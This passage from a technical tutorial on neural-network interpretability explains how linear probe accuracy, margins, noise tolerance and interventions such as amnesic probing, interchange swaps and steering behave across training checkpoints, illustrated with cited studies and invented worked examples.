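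One experiment used a network of 100 hidden units. The label was the parity of ten entries and the shortcut was the parity of four, with ρ = 0.9. The output first became fully correlated with the shortcut, and the network learned the intended feature later. Refitting the last layer improved accuracy on the intended feature throughout training, most of all early on.

According to the theory, the shortcut has a head start because its initial gradient is stronger. In an input with n entries, the initial gradient towards a parity feature shrinks by a factor of roughly √n for each additional entry in the product. The shortcut's gradient is also multiplied by 2ρ − 1, which is 0.8 at ρ = 0.9. With 100 input entries, a four-entry shortcut would therefore have a far stronger gradient than a ten-entry label, despite the imperfect correlation.

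Once the network has learned the shortcut, the gradient towards the intended feature shrinks by the factor 4ρ(1 − ρ) derived earlier, which is 0.36 at ρ = 0.9 and about 0.04 at ρ = 0.99. Qiu and colleagues derive this factor for a network in which one part has learned the shortcut as well as possible and the rest has an output close to zero. The network reaches that state sooner when the shortcut is simpler, which helps explain why simpler shortcuts delayed the intended feature more. Qiu and colleagues measured the delay at an output correlation of 0.95, or 97.5% accuracy, and a lower threshold could have given a different delay.

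With staircase features, the network learned the easy terms of both features at the same time, so it never went through a period of having learned only the shortcut. This affects correction methods that use an early checkpoint's mistakes to identify which training examples are exceptions. These methods identified the exceptions well on the parity data, but on the staircase data the overlap between the examples they selected and the true exceptions stayed low, with a Jaccard index below 0.5. Giving the selected examples extra weight in training did not raise worst-group accuracy on the staircase data.

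Strong shortcuts also stayed decodable after the network had learned the intended feature. At ρ of about 0.6, the decoded correlation of the shortcut fell again late in training, but at high ρ it remained high, even with regularisation. The reason is visible in the loss. Suppose the network's score is γ_c times the intended feature plus γ_s times the shortcut, and let φ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The average loss is then

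−ρ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − ρ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

Before the network learns the intended feature (γ_c = 0), the best value of γ_s is log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), or 2.2 at ρ = 0.9. As γ_c grows, the best value falls. Minimising the formula for very large γ_c gives ½ log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), half the starting value, although Qiu and colleagues write that it approaches zero. At ρ = 0.9, the best weight on the shortcut therefore never drops below 1.1. At ρ = 0.6, it falls from 0.41 to 0.20, so keeping the shortcut helps much less. Once γ_c exceeds γ_s, the network's answers follow the intended feature alone, but its confidence still depends on the shortcut.

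### Features that are decodable before behaviour changes

In the running example, shape accuracy and network accuracy rise together, though by different amounts. In other cases, they can rise at very different times. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as binary addition and breadth-first search through a graph. On many of these tasks, the loss hardly moved for a long time and then fell abruptly.

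Naidu and colleagues fitted probes to intermediate results of the standard algorithm, such as the carry in addition, using 10,000 examples, and tested them on 1,000. The baseline was the same procedure on a network with random weights. Some intermediate results became decodable while the loss was still nearly flat, and they call these quiet features. When the task was addition, the carries at the beginning of the sum became decodable first. Most of the curves compare separate training runs with increasing amounts of computation, but the same pattern appeared within single runs.

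A feature can become decodable without lowering the loss. In binary addition, for example, each digit of the sum is the exclusive-or of two input digits and the carry. A network that represents the carry but ignores one of the input digits can only guess the sum digit, because the missing digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The loss can fall quickly once the network represents all three and can combine them.

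Many quiet features became less decodable again in the runs with the most computation. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the larger runs may have found other representations, but they did not test this. Probing only finished networks could therefore miss a step that helped produce them. It is less clear how much these features mattered during the flat phase, because the experiments that removed the carry from 16-, 32- and 64-bit addition used networks with a loss close to zero. Those experiments show the carry's importance after the drop.

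In grokking, a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking in *Two Speeds of Learning* by analyzing the last hidden layer and the output layer separately. One of their tasks was to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 113. For the hidden layer, they estimated the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear classifier could still separate the classes after a random projection. A smaller number means the classes are more untangled.

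This number fell gradually, starting well before test accuracy rose. Depending on the task and network, roughly 20% to 80% of the total decrease on training inputs and 5% to 50% of the decrease on test inputs came before the jump in test accuracy. Meanwhile, the updates to the output layer favoured the training examples. The representation thus improved slowly before accuracy suddenly jumped, although for some networks most of the improvement on test inputs came during or after the jump.

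The same comparison showed that an earlier reported case of grokking on MNIST was misleading. That study had trained on only 1,000 images and multiplied the initial weights by more than four. Chou and colleagues found that linear-probe accuracy first fell during training, so the network's early failure on new images came partly from a worsening representation. With ordinary initial weights and more data, both the drop in probe accuracy and the delayed rise in test accuracy disappeared.

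A network's behaviour can also get worse while its features retain the information. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained image networks on data with some labels randomly changed. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose at first, then fell as the networks memorised the wrong labels. At each checkpoint, Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted three kinds of probe to the same partly wrong labels and tested them on correct ones.

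Two of the probes used only the geometry of the activations. One represented each class by a single direction, found by principal component analysis of that class, and the other used a subspace with several dimensions. In the best layers, their accuracy usually fell less than the network's and levelled off higher. For many networks, replacing the output weights with the single directions immediately improved accuracy on new images, so a linear output layer could have used the information in those directions.

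Logistic regression often did worse. In most networks, its accuracy fell along with the network's in at least one or two layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that the probe, like the network, fitted the wrong labels because it was trained to minimise the loss on them. They also trained their probes for a fixed 20 epochs, so incomplete fitting may have contributed. These results do not show how well a logistic regression fitted to correct labels would have done. A probe's accuracy curve can fall because of errors in the probe's own labels, even if the network has kept the feature.

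In the first layers of a ResNet-18, which have 16,384 activations, the subspace probe on the untrained network beat the trained network's best accuracy when many labels were wrong. Good accuracy from those layers at epoch 200 is therefore weak evidence of what the network learned.

### When probe accuracy reaches its ceiling

Probe accuracy on easy features can reach nearly 100% at the first trained checkpoint, which leaves almost no room to measure later changes. On 2,000 test images, the difference between 99.8% and 99.9% is two images.

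Wilam (2026) encountered this problem in *Calibrated concept profiles* with OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. Wilam recorded the model's activations at 61 points, including untrained versions, and ran probes on four of them. For each of 164 Python elements, a probe had to detect whether a piece of text was functioning as that element. For instance, the word "for" might begin a loop or appear in a comment.

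| Training text read (tokens) | Median probe accuracy | Median margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.653 | 3.2 |
| 4.19 billion | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.999 | 14.8 |

Probe accuracy rose by 0.001 while the model trained on two trillion more tokens, but the model was still changing. Wilam selected the neurons that responded most strongly to each element and set them to zero. After 4.19 billion training tokens, this typically raised the model's loss by 0.06 more than zeroing the same number of random neurons. By the end, the difference was 0.40.

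A harder task may leave more room for accuracy to vary between checkpoints, but it doesn't always. Probes that had to distinguish a "for" that begins a loop from a "for" inside a list expression scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the untrained model, but their median was 0.999 at the first trained checkpoint. The probes for moral meaning in context stayed well below the ceiling, at about 0.77. It is unclear whether the model represented no more information about moral meaning or whether averaging the activations over each sentence discarded the rest. Fitting the probe on fewer examples, or measuring Voita and Titov's code length, may also distinguish checkpoints with the same final accuracy.

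### Margin and resistance to noise

The margin is the distance of an example from the probe's boundary, counted as negative if the example is on the wrong side. For an example of class 1, the distance is

m = (w·h + b) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. It can keep growing after accuracy has reached 100%. In OpenCoder it rose between 4.19 and 83.9 billion tokens for 128 of the 164 elements, then fell by the end for 149 of them.

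However, the margin m depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation triples, m triples too, although the classes are no better separated. Leaving out the division by ‖w‖ removes this problem, but the score w·h + b depends on the penalty and, without a penalty, grows for as long as the solver runs. Dividing the margin by the spread of the scores within each class gives a more useful number, which stays the same if all activations change by a common factor.

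Reblitz-Richardson instead added random noise to the activations and recorded the smallest noise level at which the probe's accuracy fell below 0.6. The noise level is the standard deviation σ, which was the same for every activation and ranged from 0.1 to 100. A representation that tolerates little noise is called fragile.

The noise in this test shifts an example's distance from the boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. If every example had the same margin m, accuracy would be Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and would fall to 0.6 at σ ≈ 4m. The critical noise level therefore mostly summarizes the margins and depends on scale in the same way.

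The OLMo-2 results for morally loaded words show how misleading this can be:

| Step | Probe accuracy | Critical noise, raw activations | Critical noise, rescaled activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.7 | 15.0 |

On the raw activations, the representation seems to become four times as fragile after accuracy levels off. The change almost disappears when each layer's activations are rescaled to the same overall size at every checkpoint. Reblitz-Richardson recommends rescaling for comparisons between layers but considers raw noise levels safe for comparing checkpoints at one layer. The table is evidence against relying on raw noise levels across checkpoints, because a layer's scale can change during training, so these comparisons need rescaling too.

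Adding noise did reveal a difference in another experiment. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of the step-1,000 model further on three kinds of text: moral stories, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and text without a moral theme. Probe accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 in all three cases. With scale controlled, the critical noise was 1.37 after the repeated statements, 1.75 after the stories and 1.87 after the neutral text. The 95% interval for the difference between the stories and the statements ran from 0.01 to 0.91, so that difference is only just distinguishable from zero.

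### Fixed random projections

A refitted probe may improve because the network has changed or because the new fit suits the network better. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, avoided fitting by drawing 256 random directions once and keeping them fixed throughout training. They measured how strongly the activations along each direction correlated with a property of the input. For comparison, they fitted a new penalised linear regression at every checkpoint.

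The property was the size of the finished network's error on each example. In an image classifier whose accuracy rose from 1% to 71%, the squared correlation rose from 0.011 to 0.189 for the refitted regression, but only from 0.0019 to 0.0023 for the random directions. When the same type of network learned to fill in missing parts of images, the squared correlation rose from 0.062 to 0.201 for the refitted regression and from 0.0007 to 0.0048 for the random directions.

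Random projections are mainly sensitive to features that account for much of the variance. With the classifier's 192 activations, a feature that lies along one direction with average variance contributes about 1/192 of the variance of a random projection. The squared correlation between the projection and the feature would therefore be about 0.005, even if that direction encoded the feature perfectly. Because the correlation can stay flat while a feature becomes fully decodable, random projections cannot replace a refitted probe. They are more useful for checking whether a feature has come to dominate the representation. The experiments tested the method on predicting the size of an error, so its performance on a feature such as shape is unknown.

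### Refitting the probe or carrying it forward

Carrying one probe through the series, instead of refitting it, also tests whether the feature keeps roughly the same direction. The invented table below compares the two approaches for shape in the running example:

| Probe fitted at | Tested at epoch 5 | Tested at epoch 20 | Tested at epoch 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch 5 | 74% | 69% | 57% |
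| Epoch 20 | 67% | 83% | 80% |
| Epoch 200 | 56% | 79% | 90% |

The diagonal shows the accuracy of probes refitted at each epoch. A new probe reaches 90% at the end of the series, but a researcher who kept using the epoch-5 probe would see accuracy fall from 74% to 57% and might wrongly conclude that the network had lost information about shape. The epoch-20 probe still gets 80% at epoch 200, so much of the network's final representation of shape was in place by epoch 20.

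A probe trained at one epoch can remain accurate at later epochs even when the direction that separates the classes has turned quite far. Suppose the activations vary equally in all directions within each class, and the probe starts with 95% accuracy. If the separating direction turns by 35 degrees and the classes stay equally far apart, the old probe is still 91% accurate. Its accuracy falls to 79% after a turn of 60 degrees and to chance after 90 degrees.

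Turns of about 35 degrees occur in practice. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) measured the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts before and after further training. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, turned this direction by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees, and training to follow instructions turned it by 17.1 to 33.6 degrees. Directions for arbitrary groupings of the prompts turned by similar amounts under distillation, so the change was not specific to safety. The paper compared related models, and early training could turn directions much further.

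Some probes fitted at one checkpoint still work at later checkpoints of the same training run. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes a probe that predicts a language model's results on test tasks from its activations. Fitted at step 200,000, it still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the last checkpoint. Another design, which used small trainable additions to the model's weights, dropped from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. These probes predict task success rather than decode a feature of the input, so the figures show only that transfer is possible and depends on the probe.

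A carried probe can also fail because the average activation has shifted. As in the test on a new colour, refitting only the offset b shows whether the old direction still works. The refitted probe is the right choice for finding when a feature becomes decodable. A table like the one above, for a few checkpoints, then shows whether the network kept the representation it first formed.

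## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

A probe can decode shape from the last hidden layer even if shape has no effect on the network's answer. With two classes, the answer depends on a single score, v·h plus a constant, where v is the vector of output weights and h is the vector of activations. Moving the activations a distance t along a unit vector u changes this score by t(v·u), so the score stays the same if v·u = 0. In a layer with 512 activations, the directions with v·u = 0 form a 511-dimensional subspace, and a probe can decode shape from any of them.

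*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) describes a similar problem in brain recordings. A recorded signal can predict a person's response without causing it, because both depend on some unrecorded activity. The three interventions below, ordered from least to most laborious, can show whether a network's output depends on what the probe finds or only correlates with it.

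### Changing the feature in the input

The researcher repaints each test digit in the other colour and counts how often the network's answer changes. Shah and colleagues' feature randomisation works the same way. With group-balanced images, the average effect can be calculated from known accuracies and equals the output correlation that Qiu and colleagues measured. If the network's accuracy is a on images whose colour agrees with their class and c on conflicting images, the effect of colour is a − c and the effect of shape is a + c − 1. At epoch 200 of the running example, a is 0.99 and c is 0.47, so the effects are 0.52 for colour and 0.46 for shape.

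This test assumes that the edit changes only one feature. If the red ink is darker than the green, repainting also changes brightness. The test measures the feature's total effect, without showing which layer or direction carries it. Some features can't be edited separately. For example, changing a word from a noun to a verb usually means changing the word.

### Removing the probe's direction

The second test edits the activations. If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then

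h′ = h − (u·h)u

no longer varies along u. The researcher runs the rest of the network on h′ and checks whether its output gets worse. One removal is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find the feature along other directions.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore fitted a linear classifier to BERT's last layer, removed its directions, and repeated this on what remained until the classifier did no better than always giving the most common answer. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

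| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
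| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Word prediction started at 94% accuracy because BERT's input included the word being predicted. Probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much removing a property lowered word-prediction accuracy. The rank correlation in this table is −0.09, with a p-value of 0.87. Six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence. Probes found them with about 84% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing them did not lower word-prediction accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in an earlier layer. When they hid the word from BERT, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did.

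The first row shows how removal can mislead. BERT's last layer has 768 activations, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the experiments and compares the original procedure with two more precise ones. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after removal, with the random control in brackets.

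| Property | Repeated removal | Mean projection | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With the original procedure, random removal reduced BERT's performance more than removing the property did in two of three cases, so the drop in performance could not show that BERT used the property. With the newer methods, removing the property always did more damage than random removal, but the damage was much smaller than the first experiments suggested.

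For a feature with two values, mean projection needs to remove only one direction, as the slope formula for logistic regression shows. If every weight is zero, the probe gives each image the same probability, p, equal to the share of class 1. The slope along weight j is then p times the difference between the overall average of activation j and its average in class 1. Once the projection has made the class averages equal, all these slopes are zero. Because the objective is convex, zero weights minimize it, so a logistic regression trained on those images still gives every image probability p. Removing the logistic probe's own direction does not generally have this effect.

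In the running example, the class averages must come from group-balanced images, or the projection will remove colour along with shape. A non-linear layer may also recover the feature after a linear projection removes it. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

### Swapping the value between two inputs

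An interchange intervention replaces a value instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the network on a base image and a source image, then gives the base activations the source's value along u:

h′ = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base)u

If u carries shape, and the source shows a 7 and the base a 2, the network should treat the base as class 1 after the swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) score such tests by the share of swaps that produce the output a hypothesis predicts, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

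A small example shows why the choice of direction matters. A network outputs "true" only if both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. For the base (0, 1), the units are −0.34 and 0.94, and the score is −1.2. For the source (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28. Giving the base the source's x₁ should turn it into (1, 1) and make the output "true", but copying only h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". Copying the source's value along the direction in which x₁ moves both units gives 0.08, which is "true". Distributed alignment search finds such directions by gradient descent, using the output after each swap as the training signal.

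Swaps can also replace whole vectors. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes. The model computes one vector, or token, for each patch of the image, plus a CLS token from which it predicts the count. In the final layers, probes could read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those tokens had no effect. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only in the final layers.

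The middle-layer object tokens showed the opposite pattern. Probes predicted the count from them poorly, but when Huang and Chang moved the token of an object present in both images from a two-object image to a one-object image, the answer changed from one to two. They say later layers still read from these tokens. The low probe accuracy may partly be due to overfitting, since a linear probe with 768 activations per image can match any labels on 750 fitting images. Still, the swaps also suggest that the tokens hold only a rough count, because moving one object's token from a three-object image raised the answer from one to two, never to three.

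### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

A swap can change the output through a pathway that the network never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a three-unit example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* For an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is x. Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first has no connection to it and the second is always zero.

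Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, with a base of 1 and a source of 3, changes the base activations from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which matches the source's value even though neither unit carries the input to the output in normal operation. The edit took the difference between the inputs from the first unit and turned it into activity in the second.

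Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They gave it sentences that mention Mary and John and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right completion is "Mary". They trained a direction in one layer to carry the order of the names. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the layer's entire activation increased the preference by 8%. They then split the direction into a part that the layer's output weights cancel and a remainder. Swapping along the remainder alone reduced the preference by only 13.5%. A direction in the model's main stream of activations kept most of its effect in the same test. Swapping along the full direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, and swapping along the remainder reduced it by 127.5%.

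Edited activations often differ from any that the network produces naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of a class that fills a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. They measured such shifts for several common methods, including distributed alignment search. A shift is harmless if later layers cancel it, but it can activate normally inactive pathways. Adding a training term to keep edited activations close to natural ones reduced the shifts without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. A researcher who edits activations along a probe direction can at least check whether the edited activations lie further from their nearest natural neighbours than natural activations do.

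### How the penalty affects a probe's influence on the output

Probe weights depend heavily on the penalty, as the section on regularisation showed, so the results of swaps along them may too. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this for linear regression, where the weights have an exact formula. Express the activations in terms of their principal directions, which are uncorrelated with each other. Each weight then has its own separate problem. If z is the activation along one direction and f the target, both with their averages subtracted, the probe minimises

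Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the slope to zero gives w = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ / (Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ). Dividing the top and bottom by n gives

w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between z and f. (This λ applies to a summed error, so λ/n corresponds to the earlier λ.)

In a finite sample, even an unrelated direction has a small covariance with the target, typically σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations. Without a penalty, its weight is about σ_f/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as σ_z shrinks. An invented example with 8,000 inputs and σ_f = 1 shows the consequence:

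| Direction | Standard deviation | Correlation with target | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carries the feature | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated, quiet | 0.01 | 0.011 | 1.12 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, 95% of the probe's squared weight lies along the direction in which the activations barely vary. This weight hardly affects the predictions, so the probe still decodes the feature. But a swap moves the activations along the probe's direction, so it transfers only about 5% of the difference along the direction that carries the feature. With the penalty, the swap transfers nearly all of that difference.

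Emneby and colleagues tested this in two networks. The first was a four-layer transformer trained to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state, so the right output for any set of probabilities is known exactly. They fitted probes for these probabilities, changed the activations to represent different probabilities, and compared the network's output with the right output for the new probabilities.

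The second network was Llama-2-7B, completing prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". The researchers fitted probes for the birth year at layer 8, using 8,000 people and 4,096 activations. They then swapped values between two people and measured the squared difference, in decades, between the model's prediction and the true birth decade of the person whose values were swapped in. In both networks, they chose the ridge (L2) penalty that gave the lowest intervention loss, and used distributed alignment search for comparison.

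| Network and direction | Probe error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to the direction trained on swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer, no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, trained on swaps | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
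| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In Llama, intervening with the unpenalised probe gives a loss of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A held-out test would have shown that this probe was poor, because its error rose from 0.05 on the fitting data to 0.38 on new people, while the ridge probe's error stayed near 0.28. A held-out test would not have revealed the problem in the small transformer, where the unpenalised probe was more accurate than ridge even on held-out sequences, with an error of 0.0004 against 0.005, but still had almost no effect on the output.

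The main fit for the small transformer used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise cannot explain its result. Some quiet directions must covary with the target, and Emneby and colleagues do not settle why. In Llama, they also searched the 100 directions with the largest unpenalised weights for any combination that moved the output, and found none. The ridge probe gave little weight to a direction that varied about 6,700 times as much as its own, so it was not simply following the largest variance. Too strong a penalty made the swaps worse again.

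The study covers continuous targets and only one language model. The theory shows why an unpenalised probe can fail, but doesn't guarantee that a ridge probe finds what the network uses. Even the best direction in Llama left a typical error of about 2.5 decades. The researchers also measured the main intervention losses on the same data they used to choose the penalty and train the comparison directions, so these losses may be somewhat optimistic.

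There is no matching theory for logistic probes yet. For two equally common classes, one step of Newton's method from zero weights gives w = cov/(variance/4 + λ), with λ as in the earlier logistic objective, so low-variance directions start with the same advantage. The formula stops holding once the predictions become confident. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of interventions on language models, provides suggestive evidence from classification. In its smallest model, interventions using linear probes had an effect on the output of 0.80 to 0.85 without a penalty and 1.05 to 1.18 with an L2 penalty. With an L1 penalty, the effect was at most 0.41 and fell to zero when the penalty was strongest.

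Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied two-valued concepts in three language models. They tested how well different directions decode a concept and how well they steer the model, which means adding the direction to the activations to change the output. The directions ranged from the plain difference between the class averages to one that adjusts for the variation within each class. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for decoding was. For truthfulness, the best decoder had only 21% to 64% of the plain difference's steering effect, but for sentiment it steered about as well. They calculated the directions from a formula, so the result does not directly cover trained logistic probes, but it suggests testing the difference between class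 averages as well as the probe's weights.

### When steering works but decoding fails

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested six language models on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, Nadaf averaged the activations for prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for prompts without them. Adding this difference to the activations often made the model perform the task. To decode the answer, Nadaf applied the model's output layer to the activations at intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens.

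In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens failed at every layer. The reverse happened in three. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the right answer 88% of the time, while the logit lens had it among its top ten predictions 5.6% of the time. Because the logit lens is not fitted to the activations, a trained linear probe might have done better. A non-linear probe decoded the answer in five of the ten cases. Three of the other five, which concerned the colours of objects, are inconclusive because the probe scored well but a control with shuffled labels scored at least as well, since there are so few possible colours.

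Nadaf concludes that the added vector works like an instruction, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out. If so, the capital need not be in the activations at the point where the vector acts, and a probe for it would fail there even though adding the vector controls the answer.

A low probe score is weak evidence that a network doesn't use a feature. The network may encode the feature non-linearly, as in the exclusive-or examples, or in another layer or token. The probe's regularization penalty may be too strong, or the dataset used to fit it too small. The network may also use an intermediate result that differs from the label the researcher chose. A zero weight in an accurate probe is no better evidence. If one signal affects the output only through a second, a probe that has the second doesn't need the first and can give it zero weight, even though both signals are causes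 of the output.

Low accuracy along a single direction rules out even less. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that the direction with the strongest effect on Qwen3-VL-8B's output distinguished two tasks with only 54% accuracy. Random directions averaged 82.5%, and a probe on all the activations reached 100%.

### Plotting decodability and use across epochs

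For the running example, the effects of shape and colour follow from the group accuracies given earlier, so the first version of this test needs no new experiments:

| Epoch | Shape probe | Effect of shape on answer | Colour probe | Effect of colour on answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 62% | 0.00 | 93% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 66% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 83% | 0.32 | 100% | 0.66 |
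| 50 | 88% | 0.42 | 100% | 0.56 |
| 200 | 90% | 0.46 | 100% | 0.52 |

The researcher can plot probe accuracy on the horizontal axis and effect on the vertical, with one point per checkpoint. Accuracy and effect both rise steadily for shape. The effect for colour jumps after one epoch, then falls while probe accuracy stays the same.

To test the probe's direction as well, the researcher adds a swap at each checkpoint:

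1. Choose pairs of test images with the same colour but different shape classes, and keep the same pairs throughout.
2. Take the shape direction from that checkpoint's probe. If the fit used standardised activations, divide each weight by that activation's standard deviation to get the direction in the original activations.
3. Swap the value along this direction and record how often the answer changes to the source's class.
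4. Repeat with random directions, with the difference between class averages, and with probes fitted at several values of C.

Dividing by the standard deviation in step 2 gives large weights to units whose activations vary little, so swapping activations along the probe's direction may have little effect even if the probe decodes well. A probe fitted to the raw activations is also worth testing. At the last hidden layer, swapping along the difference between class averages changes the score, on average, by as much as replacing the whole activation. This happens because the output layer is linear, so it isn't evidence that the network stores shape along that one direction. Swaps at earlier layers are more informative.

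She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, ran a related test on checkpoints of a language model. They took the main direction of difference between paired prompts for an emotion and added it to the activations. For anger, this had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect began to rise sharply, although the model could already express anger when prompted. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer.

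She and colleagues multiplied the direction by 40 at every checkpoint. If the activations grew or shrank during training, the same addition changed them by a smaller or larger amount relative to their size, which could shift the apparent onset. A swap avoids this because the size of the edit comes from the difference between two real inputs at the same checkpoint.
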